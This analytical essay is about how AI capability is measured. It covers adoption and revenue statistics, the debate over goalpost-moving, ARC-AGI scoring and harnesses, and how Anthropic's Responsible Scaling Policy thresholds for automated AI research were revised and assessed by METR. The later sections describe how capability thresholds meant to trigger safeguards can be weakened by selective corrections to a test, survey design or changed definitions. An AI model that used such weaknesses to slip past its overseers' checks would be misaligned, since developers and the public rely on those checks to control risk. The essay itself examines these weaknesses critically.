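Figures for AI adoption vary widely because they measure different things. He and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which more than 70% of programmers said they used AI every day, and a 2025 Google report that put adoption at 90%. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a model to recognise AI-written code and, in *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States. According to METR, Claude Code alone wrote about 4% of all commits on GitHub in early 2026. By April 2026, about 90% of pull requests at the company He and colleagues studied were labelled as AI-written.

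All of these figures could be right. Someone who asks AI one question a day and someone who delegates nearly everything to it both count as daily users. Measuring how much code AI writes distinguishes between them, but doesn't show whether the code was useful. The figures also cover only programming, where AI adoption is more advanced than in other office work, so they are weak evidence of adoption by firms in general.

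Spending measures how much people will pay, which seems closer to value, but it can grow much faster than output. At He and colleagues' company, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per programmer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per programmer grew by a factor of only about 1.7. The company was therefore spending more than ten times as much on Claude Code per pull request. Measured by the AI supplier's revenue, the change would have looked much larger than it did when measured by the company's output.

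Revenue can also understate what AI does. Barak notes that the price of a given level of AI ability has been falling by a factor of ten or more each year. If customers get the same work done for a tenth of the price, the supplier's revenue from that work falls by 90%, even though customers are better off.

AI companies' sales figures also need care because many are run rates, which usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, and tend to come from company statements or leaks instead of audited accounts. Suppose a company's monthly revenue grows by the same percentage each month, from $1 billion in January to $2 billion in December. Its run rate at the end of the year is $24 billion, but it has earned only about $17 billion that year.

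### Slow diffusion or missing ability?

If AI scores well on tests but changes little outside them, the tests may have overstated what it can do, or the ability may be real and firms may be slow to use it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls the second explanation "cope", an excuse for systems that can't do the work. He argues that skilled immigrants fit into the economy almost at once, and that AI with the same abilities should spread even faster. It could read all of a firm's messages and documents in minutes, and an employer who found one good AI worker could copy it instead of risking another bad hire.

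Patel thinks AI lacks the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. But every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and each has many other such small tasks. It wouldn't be worth building a training process for each one, and a human assistant wouldn't need one.

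People on the other side of this dispute point to earlier technologies. They include He and colleagues, who cite research showing that the computers firms bought between the 1970s and the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganised work, taught new skills and let more people make decisions. When OpenAI's researchers introduced GDPval, they similarly noted that technologies take years to spread.

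Patel's comparison with immigrants also leaves out how much society has already done to make hiring people easy. Firms know how to pay and supervise a new employee, and courts know whom to hold responsible. The agent that ran the Stockholm café couldn't use Sweden's digital identity system, and a more intelligent agent would have had the same problem. Law and custom may therefore delay the adoption of AI even when it could do the work.

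Patel could answer that much of the reorganisation is needed only because AI can't learn as people do. A new employee picks up a firm's unwritten rules by watching, but the firm has to write them down for an AI agent. If so, the two sides are partly describing the same obstacle, and they disagree about whether better AI or better preparation by firms will remove it first.

Patel's main evidence is revenue. He says knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and that firms would pay trillions for AI that could replace them, but that AI companies' revenue in December 2025 was too low by four orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 10,000. If wages were $30 trillion, that would put revenue at $3 billion. The comparison is very rough, and it goes out of date quickly when revenue is growing fast.

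| Combined yearly revenue of AI companies | How many times smaller than $30 trillion |
|---|---|
| $3 billion | 10,000 |
| $30 billion | 1,000 |
| $300 billion | 100 |
| $3 trillion | 10 |

Patel expects AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 without having automated all knowledge work, so rapid growth in their run rates wouldn't refute him. A remaining gap between their revenue and knowledge workers' wages wouldn't prove him right either, because companies might charge less than a worker's wage for AI that could do the worker's job. Patel expects competition between AI companies to stay fierce, and that could push prices down towards the cost of computing.

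If ability is the main limit, a firm that keeps using the same model should soon stop making further gains, and a model that learns on the job should spread quickly even through badly organised firms. If organisation is the main limit, a firm should keep gaining from the same model as the firm changes how people work, and new firms should benefit sooner than old ones.

It's unclear whether the company He and colleagues studied supports the second view. It offered unlimited AI and still took ten months to approach its target, but Anthropic released better models in September 2025, November 2025 and February 2026, while the programmers were still gaining experience. He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of experience. When they tested an imaginary model release in August 2025, its apparent effect was as large as those of the real releases.

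A better test would keep some teams on an old model for two years while similar teams upgraded. If the first group kept improving, that would be evidence for slow diffusion. If its output levelled off while the second group's rose, that would be evidence for Patel's view. It would be hard to find programmers willing to stay on the old model.

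## Is changing the criteria a correction or an evasion?

When AI passes a test and little changes, Patel blames the AI and others blame slow firms. Some people instead think sceptics keep changing the conditions for success because they don't want to admit that a machine has met them.

The accusation of evasion is older than language models. Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think*, her history of AI, that once AI solves a problem, people stop treating the solution as evidence of intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks remarked in 2002 that people who understand how a system works often dismiss it as just computation. Researchers call this the AI effect. Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems in AI, and most people now regard both as ordinary software. If every solved problem stops counting, nothing AI achieves can count as a success.

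Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make a similar charge in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, an invited comment in *Nature*, arguing that today's language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their reasoning that people infer understanding from conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, without looking inside each other's heads. They say that no single test is conclusive, but that evidence accumulates, and should do so in the same way for machines.

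Chen and colleagues use three levels of evidence, according to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next is expert performance, such as winning olympiad gold medals and solving doctorate-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues say the best models have reached the first two levels. They object that industry leaders often set standards by profitability instead of intelligence, and demand perfect reliability, instant learning or revolutionary discoveries, which nobody requires of an individual person. People also have false memories and assert them confidently.

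Results from Turing's game provide some support. In March 2025, other researchers at the same university reported that interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be. Turing had predicted only that interrogators would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the human correctly.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, objects to judging intelligence by results alone. An enormous table could list a good reply to every possible conversation, and nobody would call the table intelligent. When a person answers well, we also know that a human brain produced the answer, and Maudlin thinks taking that into account is proper reasoning, not bias. He adds that philosophers have raised this objection from the beginning. People who made it before any machine could hold a conversation can't fairly be accused of changing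 their minds afterwards.

Another commenter, Daniel Story, suggests that Chen and colleagues changed their own standard. Their definition starts from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. But when critics object that a language model has no body, Chen and colleagues call the demand for one anthropocentric and cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and a speech synthesiser. Story replies that their definition already refers to humans, and that controlling a body is one of the things humans do. If he is right, people can change the criteria in an AI system's favour as well as against it.

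### Patel's defence

Patel concedes in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that people who doubt AI often do move the goalposts, and that it is easy to forget how much AI has improved. But he thinks some changes to the criteria are justified. If he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. Models have since acquired general understanding, the ability to learn from a few examples, and reasoning, which people had thought would be enough for AGI, yet knowledge workers still have their jobs. Patel concludes that there is more to intelligence and labour than he had realised, and that his old definition of AGI was too narrow.

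The outcome Patel cares about is AI that can completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and reasoning was only a sign that it was coming. When a sign appears and the outcome doesn't follow, a forecaster ought to look for better signs. It would be an evasion if AI did automate those jobs and Patel then said that real intelligence also required manual work such as plumbing.

Patel treats intelligence and the ability to do a job as the same thing when he says that the low revenue of AI companies shows his definition of AGI was too narrow. Chen and colleagues reply to this kind of argument that profit is something intelligence may produce, not part of what intelligence is. Both sides have a point, because revenue bears on whether AI can do a job, while Chen and colleagues are asking whether it is intelligent. We can't conclude from missing revenue that Gemini 3 lacks intelligence, or from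 a gold medal in mathematics that it could run an office. In 2020 it was easy to assume that the two questions would have the same answer.

Patel also expects to change his criteria again. He now considers learning on the job the main ability AI lacks. He thinks AI companies will have made significant progress on it by 2030, and that he will then be naming other missing abilities. This is candid, but it means he can't consistently say that learning on the job is sufficient, only that AI needs it along with other abilities he can't yet name. He would have to admit a mistake if AI automated nearly all knowledge work without learning on the job.

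### Chess, pronouns and a list of conditions

Patel's argument depends on a pattern in which AI passes a test and little changes as a result. The best-known example is chess, where IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Many people had regarded chess as a sign of intelligence because people have to plan and think to play it well. After the match, critics said Deep Blue had won by brute force, examining huge numbers of possible moves.

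Saying after Deep Blue's win that chess doesn't require general intelligence sounds like the AI effect, but the critics could support it. Deep Blue could only play chess, so it was a counterexample to the belief that a machine would need general intelligence to beat a champion. Nobody had to wait for economic statistics to see that. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham agreed to call chess a loss for people who look for signs of AGI, although he thought work on it had been part of the same long effort. Any critics who had once said that no machine could win without human insight also had a mistake to admit.

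Winograd schemas, the puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, are a harder case. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed them as a test in 2011, partly because a machine can't pass them with evasive small talk, as it might in Turing's game. Language models reached about 90% on the original set in 2019, but in 2021 there was still little sign of economic effects. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and soon millions of people were giving computers instructions in ordinary sentences.

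Burnham therefore thinks it is unfair to say that nothing followed. He believes that if AI had stopped improving at GPT-4, before reasoning models, firms would still have spent years finding uses for it, and it would have been a once-a-decade technology. Adamczewski had asked about a different stopping point, when systems first did well on Winograd schemas. Those systems could resolve pronouns but were little help with anyone's work. Passing the test was a good sign of where the technology was heading, but a poor guide to what those systems could already do. People who say a test "failed" should specify which of these they expected it to show.

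Burnham remembered Winograd schemas being on a list of five things that would show AGI had arrived, but not where the list came from. The forecasting site Metaculus uses a similar list in its question about "weakly general" AI. To qualify, a single system must pass a version of the Turing test, resolve Winograd schemas, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a limited amount of play. It must also be unified enough to, for example, explain its answers to the maths questions, so four separate programs as narrow as Deep Blue wouldn't qualify.

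AI has met several of these conditions in some form, including GPT-4.5's success at the imitation game and GPT-4-era scores on the SAT. But different systems met them, under different rules from the ones Metaculus set, so those results don't count as a pass that had no effect. A list like this has the opposite weakness, since its slowest item decides the date. A system could change office work completely while still failing at *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the announcement that weakly general AI had arrived would then come after its effects instead of before them.

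For a related reason, Adamczewski doesn't find the AGI label very useful. AI is much better at some things than at others, so it could have huge effects on society long before one system can do nearly everything a person can. Burnham is more sympathetic to lists and thinks a varied collection of tasks has been a better guide than any single task.

### How much a disappointing pass should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how far Patel's argument goes. Suppose a researcher is 70% sure that a test is valid, meaning that any system that passes it really can do the work in question. If the test is valid, there is a 30% chance that no effect will be visible by the time the researcher looks, because firms adopt technology slowly. If the test isn't valid, the chance of seeing no effect is 95%. A system passes, and the researcher sees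 no effect. The probability that the test is valid is now

$$P(\text{valid} \mid \text{no effect}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.95} \approx 0.42$$

The researcher should now think, as Patel did, that the test is more likely to be invalid than valid. But it still has a 42% chance of being valid, so the disappointment has not refuted it.

The figure of 30% depends on how long the researcher waits. Suppose that the effects of a valid pass take *L* years to appear on average, and that in any month when they haven't yet appeared, they are as likely to appear as in any other. The chance of still seeing nothing after *t* years is then

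$$e^{-t/L}$$

Putting this in place of the 30% gives the following probabilities that the test is valid, if no effect has appeared:

| Years since the pass | Average lag of 2 years | Average lag of 5 years | Average lag of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 67% | 69% |
| 2 | 47% | 62% | 67% |
| 5 | 17% | 47% | 60% |
| 10 | 2% | 25% | 47% |

After five years without any effects, someone who expected a two-year lag should have almost given up on the test, while someone who expected a ten-year lag should hardly have changed their mind. They can agree on what happened and still disagree about what it means. A person who picks the lag afterwards can reach nearly any conclusion. Defenders of a test can always ask for a few more years, and critics can always say the effects should have come already.

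People also disagree about what counts as an effect. If the researcher in the first example had seen a clear effect, the probability that the test was valid would have risen from 70% to 97%. Burnham and Adamczewski disagreed over GPQA partly because Burnham counts investment in AI as an effect.

Investment is weaker evidence that a test is valid than a change in how much work gets done, because investors read benchmark scores, and a high score on a misleading test can attract money. Suppose there is a 70% chance of heavy investment after a pass on a valid test and a 50% chance after a pass on an invalid one. If the probability that the test is valid starts at 70%, seeing the investment raises it only to 77%.

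### Thermometers

Bayes' rule can show that a test is probably bad, but it doesn't help build a better one. Building a better test is difficult when people don't agree on how to measure the quality being tested. Physicists once had the same difficulty with temperature, as the philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

People first trusted instruments for measuring heat because the readings roughly agreed with what felt hot and cold. Later they used the instruments to correct their sense of hot and cold. If you hold one hand in cold water and the other in hot water, then put both into a bowl of lukewarm water, it feels warm to the first hand and cool to the second, but a thermometer gives a single reading.

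But they still didn't know which thermometer to trust. Mercury thermometers rely on mercury expanding evenly as it gets hotter. To check that it does, they needed to know the true temperature, and for that they needed a thermometer that somebody had already checked.

In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, so they couldn't all be right. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different densities. This didn't prove that air thermometers were accurate, but it gave him a reason to prefer them. Physicists later worked out a theory of temperature that didn't depend on any particular substance, and used it to correct the air thermometers. Chang calls this epistemic iteration. Scientists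 start with an imperfect standard, use it to develop a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first.

Similarly, people started with a rough idea of intelligence, based on what clever people can do, and made chess a test of it. Deep Blue's victory then corrected the idea by showing that a machine can play superb chess without being able to do the other things clever people do. On this view, people who changed their minds about chess were learning what intelligence involves.

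Regnault's method also suggests a practical check for benchmarks. Designers could write two tests to the same specification, with different questions, and see whether both put AI systems in the same order with similar gaps between them. If they don't, at least one test is measuring something its designers didn't intend. Designers can run this check without knowing how capable any of the systems really is.

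The comparison with temperature fails because AI companies change their systems in response to benchmarks, whereas water kept boiling at the same temperature after instrument makers began using its boiling point to mark their scales. Two AI tests may agree because they measure the same ability, or because developers have trained their models for both. A benchmark can also become a worse measure even if its questions stay the same, while a good thermometer from 1850 still works. Regnault's check would therefore need new questions for every generation of models, and even then developers might have trained their models on similar tasks.

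### What an honest change looks like

These cases suggest four signs that a change of criteria is justified:

- **Timing.** The critics announce the new criterion before they see how AI does on it. Otherwise they can choose one that gives the answer they want, just as they can choose a convenient lag.
- **Explanation.** The critics can say how a system passed the old test without having the expected ability. With Deep Blue, the explanation was that searching through moves is enough to win at chess.
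- **Prediction.** The new criterion implies something that could turn out to be false, such as that systems with high scores will also do better at some other kind of work.
- **Symmetry.** Some possible result would lead the critics to conclude that AI is more capable than they had thought.

Suppose AI systems score near the maximum on a coding benchmark, and a critic says that real programming is about taste. The critic may be right, but if they can't say how to recognise taste, no AI system will ever be able to prove that it has any. Another critic makes an objection that can be tested. She says the benchmark was too easy because every task came with complete instructions, so she removes some of the details, predicts that scores will fall by half, and promises to drop the objection if they don't.

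### ARC-AGI, versions 1 and 2

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are a good case for applying these signs because their designers have replaced them twice and explained why each time. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first in 2019. According to *ARC-AGI*, a page by ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmarks, he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills on unknown tasks. Each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. For example, the rule might make objects fall as if pulled by gravity. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

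| Version | What the solver has to do | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find a rule from a few examples | 55.5% (contest winner, 2024) | 87.5% (OpenAI's o3, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Combine several ideas in one rule | 1–2% (o3, 2025) | 24.0% (contest winner, 2025) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learn a game without instructions | 0.37% (best model, March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

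Contest entries have to run on limited hardware, so the table doesn't show a steady trend. o3 also needed a lot of computing power to reach its score on the first version.

*Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes Chollet's written presentation of o3's result, in which he called ARC-AGI a critical benchmark for detecting breakthroughs but "not an acid test for AGI", and proposed a new version. A suspicious reader could call this an excuse, since he wrote it just as o3 passed the test. But ARC Prize (2025) also gave AI credit when it launched the second version, saying the first had pinpointed the moment in late 2024 when AI moved beyond pure memorisation.

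A system could also pass the first version without general intelligence. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* points out that the tasks have a very specific structure. Each has a single correct answer, and the solver has to find the simplest rule that fits the examples. *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), from the technology company Cognizant, describes a very small model that takes advantage of this. The company trained it from scratch on only ARC data, and after about four hours on one processor, it solved about 76% of the public evaluation tasks. Cognizant reported this result itself, and public tasks are a weaker test than secret ones. Even so, a program that can't hold a conversation scored higher than the 2024 contest winner, though on a different set of tasks.

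The same small model solved only about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. The designers meant this version to test whether a system can combine ideas it has already learned, and the drop is some evidence that they had made the shortcut harder to use. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered the contest on the new version, and that the year's defining theme was the refinement loop, in which a program improves its solution to each task step by step.

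### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring

The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that Chollet was already preparing a third version of his test when o3 was scoring 1–2% on the second. His foundation released a preview of it in July 2025. AI hadn't just passed the second version, so that can't be why he changed the test, and the timing is much better than it was in 2024.

The new version also changed what the solver has to do. Earlier versions gave the solver all the information it needed. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the third version puts an AI system in a simple turn-based game without telling it what the controls do or how to win. The system has to explore, work out the rules, choose a goal and plan how to reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no instructions solved all 135 games, while the best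 models scored under 1%.

That comparison is less simple than it sounds. The score for each level depends on how many actions the AI needs (*a*) and how many a person needed (*h*):

$$\text{score} = \min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

The scoring formula compares the number of actions an AI takes with the number taken by the second-best of ten first-time human players. The designers squared the ratio to discourage systems from winning by trying everything, so an AI that solves every level but takes ten times as many actions as that player scores only 1%. A person who solved every level with one and a half times as many actions would score 44%. The claim that "humans score 100%" therefore means that people can solve the games, not that an ordinary player would get full marks.

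The very low scores in March still reflected a real failure to solve levels. The designers planned to stop an AI once it had used five times as many actions as the person, so any level it solved would earn at least 4%. Under this rule, a model that scored 0.37% can have solved at most about 9% of the levels, with later levels weighted more heavily, as in the benchmark.

At launch, the official leaderboard excluded custom harnesses because the people who build a harness for a particular game can work out part of the solution themselves. This happened in a trial described by The Decoder, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game with a harness built for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar game.

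### The two scores of September 2026

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's own earlier reasoning, and condenses long conversations so that it can go on using them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

| Astra's effort setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
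|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The effort setting greatly affects scores with the Standard harness but barely affects them with the Adapter. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with the Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to none. The Standard harness therefore seems to measure, in large part, how well a model can recover its understanding of a game from its own notes. The people who set the baseline didn't have to do this, because they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. In this respect, the Adapter compares AI with people more fairly.

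The Standard harness is better for comparing AI models because it tests them all in the same way. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol. The Next Web also reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, after scoring 30.2% without it.

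If ARC Prize moved the goalposts by accepting the Adapter, it moved them in AI's favour. The decision fits the purpose of the original ban, which was to keep out strategies that people had devised for particular games. An AI system's own earlier reasoning is not such a strategy, and the Adapter uses features that OpenAI offers to any developer. The decision would have been more convincing if ARC Prize had announced it before anyone knew Astra's score. ARC Prize now publishes and labels both results, so readers can choose the one that answers their question.

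ARC Prize also says that Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. That is impressive, but the median player is an easier baseline to beat than the second-best of ten, which the scoring formula used at launch.

### Is any score high enough?

According to The Next Web, OpenAI declared that the age of AGI had begun, largely because of the 99.9% score. ARC Prize called Astra's result a step change and a major milestone but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for AGI was lacking.

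This refusal was consistent with the foundation's statement at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* made a bolder claim in its headline, but reported Chollet as saying that a rapid rise in scores would mean real progress towards AGI. The scores did rise rapidly, and ARC Prize called it progress, so the test was able to count in AI's favour.

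ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A set of games with fixed rules and definite endings can show that a system lacks this ability, but no score on them could show that a system has it. Even after a perfect score, ARC Prize could still say that the system is not AGI. It has been open about this limit, though the name "ARC-AGI" encourages people to expect more.

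The foundation's prediction is also hard to judge so far. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) said that earlier versions had predicted and tracked breakthroughs such as reasoning models and coding agents, and that the new one pointed to AI that can explore and adapt in unfamiliar situations. If that is right, Astra should be much better than its predecessor at work outside the games. Its high scores on new maths problems and recent software flaws fit the prediction. But The Next Web reports that when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran its own broad set of tests at launch, Astra scored 61, the same as the model it replaced, and did worse on a benchmark weighted by economic importance. Neither result is good evidence of how Astra would do in unfamiliar jobs, where nobody has given it instructions. Trying Astra and Sol on such jobs would test the prediction more directly.

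The series has another weakness in how its designers choose tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between AI and people "definitionally a moving target" that requires new versions of the test as AI improves. Suppose people can solve 1,000 kinds of puzzle and AI can solve 950. AI will score 0% on a test built from the other 50. If AI can solve 990 a year later, it will still score 0% on a new test built from the remaining ten, although the gap has shrunk by four-fifths.

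Designers could correct for this by reporting how hard it was to find tasks that AI couldn't do. If they tried kinds of puzzle at random, in the first year they would need about 20 attempts on average to find a suitable one, and in the second year 100. How long each version of ARC-AGI lasts is a rougher measure of this difficulty. AI took five years to reach a high score on the first version, but less than six months on the third. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham joked that AGI would arrive with ARC-AGI-6, then said he found the idea fairly plausible.

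TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026) reports that in March the foundation was planning yearly releases up to a fifth version. Well before Astra's result, it had therefore announced that it would replace the third version, though not what the replacement would test. In September, ARC Prize was still considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger already refer to ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation and sketch how their program might attempt it.

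The earlier versions were persuasive partly because ordinary people could solve the coloured grids and the games, so an AI system that failed lacked an ability most people have. A test of innovation would lose that advantage, because most people never make an original discovery. If the fourth version requires one, an AI system could fail it and still be as capable as nearly everyone alive, and Chen and colleagues would be right to complain that the standard had become higher for machines than for people.

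## Revising tests that decisions depend on

Replacing an ARC Prize benchmark doesn't force anyone to delay a product, but changing other tests can affect what AI developers must do. An AI company may promise to add safeguards or stop training once its models reach a certain level of ability, and a law may impose duties on anyone whose model exceeds a threshold. Such rules restrain people only if they are set in advance, since a company that can move the threshold whenever a model gets close has promised very little. But keeping a faulty test means basing expensive or dangerous decisions on a bad measurement.

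Even when every correction to a test is right, the new score can mislead if the people making the corrections stop once they get the result they want. Suppose a company has promised to tighten security if a model solves 80% of a test's 100 tasks, and a model solves 82. The staff look for faults and find 12 tasks with leaked answers, all of which the model solved. Removing those tasks lowers the score to 70 of 88, or 79.5%, and the company goes ahead without tightening security. If the staff had kept looking, they might have found eight tasks on which the grader had rejected correct answers, which would have raised the score to 89%.

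### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In October 2024 Anthropic added a threshold for AI that does AI research, because such AI could speed up progress so much that the company could no longer keep up with new dangers. Anthropic said a model would cross the threshold if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", or if it dramatically sped up effective scaling, the combined growth in computing power and how efficiently developers use it.

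The same update changed the role of tests. The first version had specified placeholder tests of autonomy, using tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. From October 2024, Anthropic instead had to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold, using whatever tests it thought best. It explained that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or give warnings too early.

By February 2026, Claude models had saturated most of the automated tests. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had said the same in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the safety documents it publishes with its models.

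Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to decide whether Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer available was a chance of less than 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would have recorded that nobody thought the model met the threshold. Five people initially gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds, but one of the five never directly answered the question. The survey's title and introduction also told employees that Anthropic would use it to make this decision.

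METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show it. It relied instead on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report of the model automating a field of research. It also objected that AI could dramatically speed up research without replacing all the researchers, for instance by running every experiment while people chose the direction.

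### The rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February, two weeks after the decision about Opus 4.6, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause. It argued that if one company stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the industry should do. The company promises to delay a model that crosses the research threshold only in certain cases, such as when it has a significant lead, or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched.

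Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as replacing a binary trigger with more flexible responses. In Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin says Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

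The defence is accurate, but it means that the original promise was weaker than many people had thought. Anthropic's argument about competitors would apply even if the company had a perfect test for dangerous research ability. So the rewrite changed what Anthropic would do about a dangerous result, at a time when its tests could no longer show that its models were safely below the threshold.

Anthropic also changed the threshold itself several times:

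| Date | Condition |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI can do an entry-level researcher's whole job, or dramatically speeds up effective scaling |
| March 2025 | The same two conditions, as separate thresholds |
| February 2026 | AI can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | Clarified: the pace of progress in AI capabilities must double, not researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | AI can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of AI, and seems likely to accelerate further |

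Anthropic defines a doubling as making as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. If effective scaling normally grows ninefold in a year, a doubling means 81-fold growth (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Anthropic compares that progress with both the pace it would expect without significant AI help and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

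Under the July revision, the threshold is not crossed if AI only makes up for a slowdown. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the usual pace of progress, but AI doubled it again. AI would then account for half of the progress, but that would not count because Anthropic wants to detect progress that keeps accelerating. It admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic published reasons for the April and July changes that are specific enough to dispute. But both changes ruled out an interpretation under which the threshold would have been reached sooner. So did changing the test's standard from one entry-level researcher to the entire research staff. On the other hand, the July text lets Anthropic count a doubling that it expects but hasn't yet observed.

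### How close to double?

In August, Anthropic reported that AI was less than doubling the speed of its progress. It still considered the risk from automated research low, but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the document, says it was less confident because its best task-based tests had saturated. METR saw the private version, and Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) says METR calculated from that version's figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but calls it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

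METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Extra computing power didn't explain the change. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR's estimate depends on which models are counted. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that including Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

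On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it stated in a filing for its stock market listing that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. As Zinner says, both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's future progress.

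A forecast lets a company act earlier than it could if it waited for benchmark trends to confirm a doubling. Anthropic had admitted in an earlier filing that it noticed a past acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast, and Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

### When nobody can rule it out

The consequences of an uncertain result depend on where the burden of proof lies. Anthropic's older rules allowed it to deploy a model if the model was sufficiently far from the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Under the 2026 policy, the research threshold counts as crossed once Anthropic determines that it has been. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes 2, so it doesn't settle whether progress has doubled. With that result, a company that must prove it is below the threshold would have to add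 safeguards, while one that acts only on proof of a doubling could carry on without them. Anthropic did decide that it had met the threshold, but it based that decision on its own forecast.

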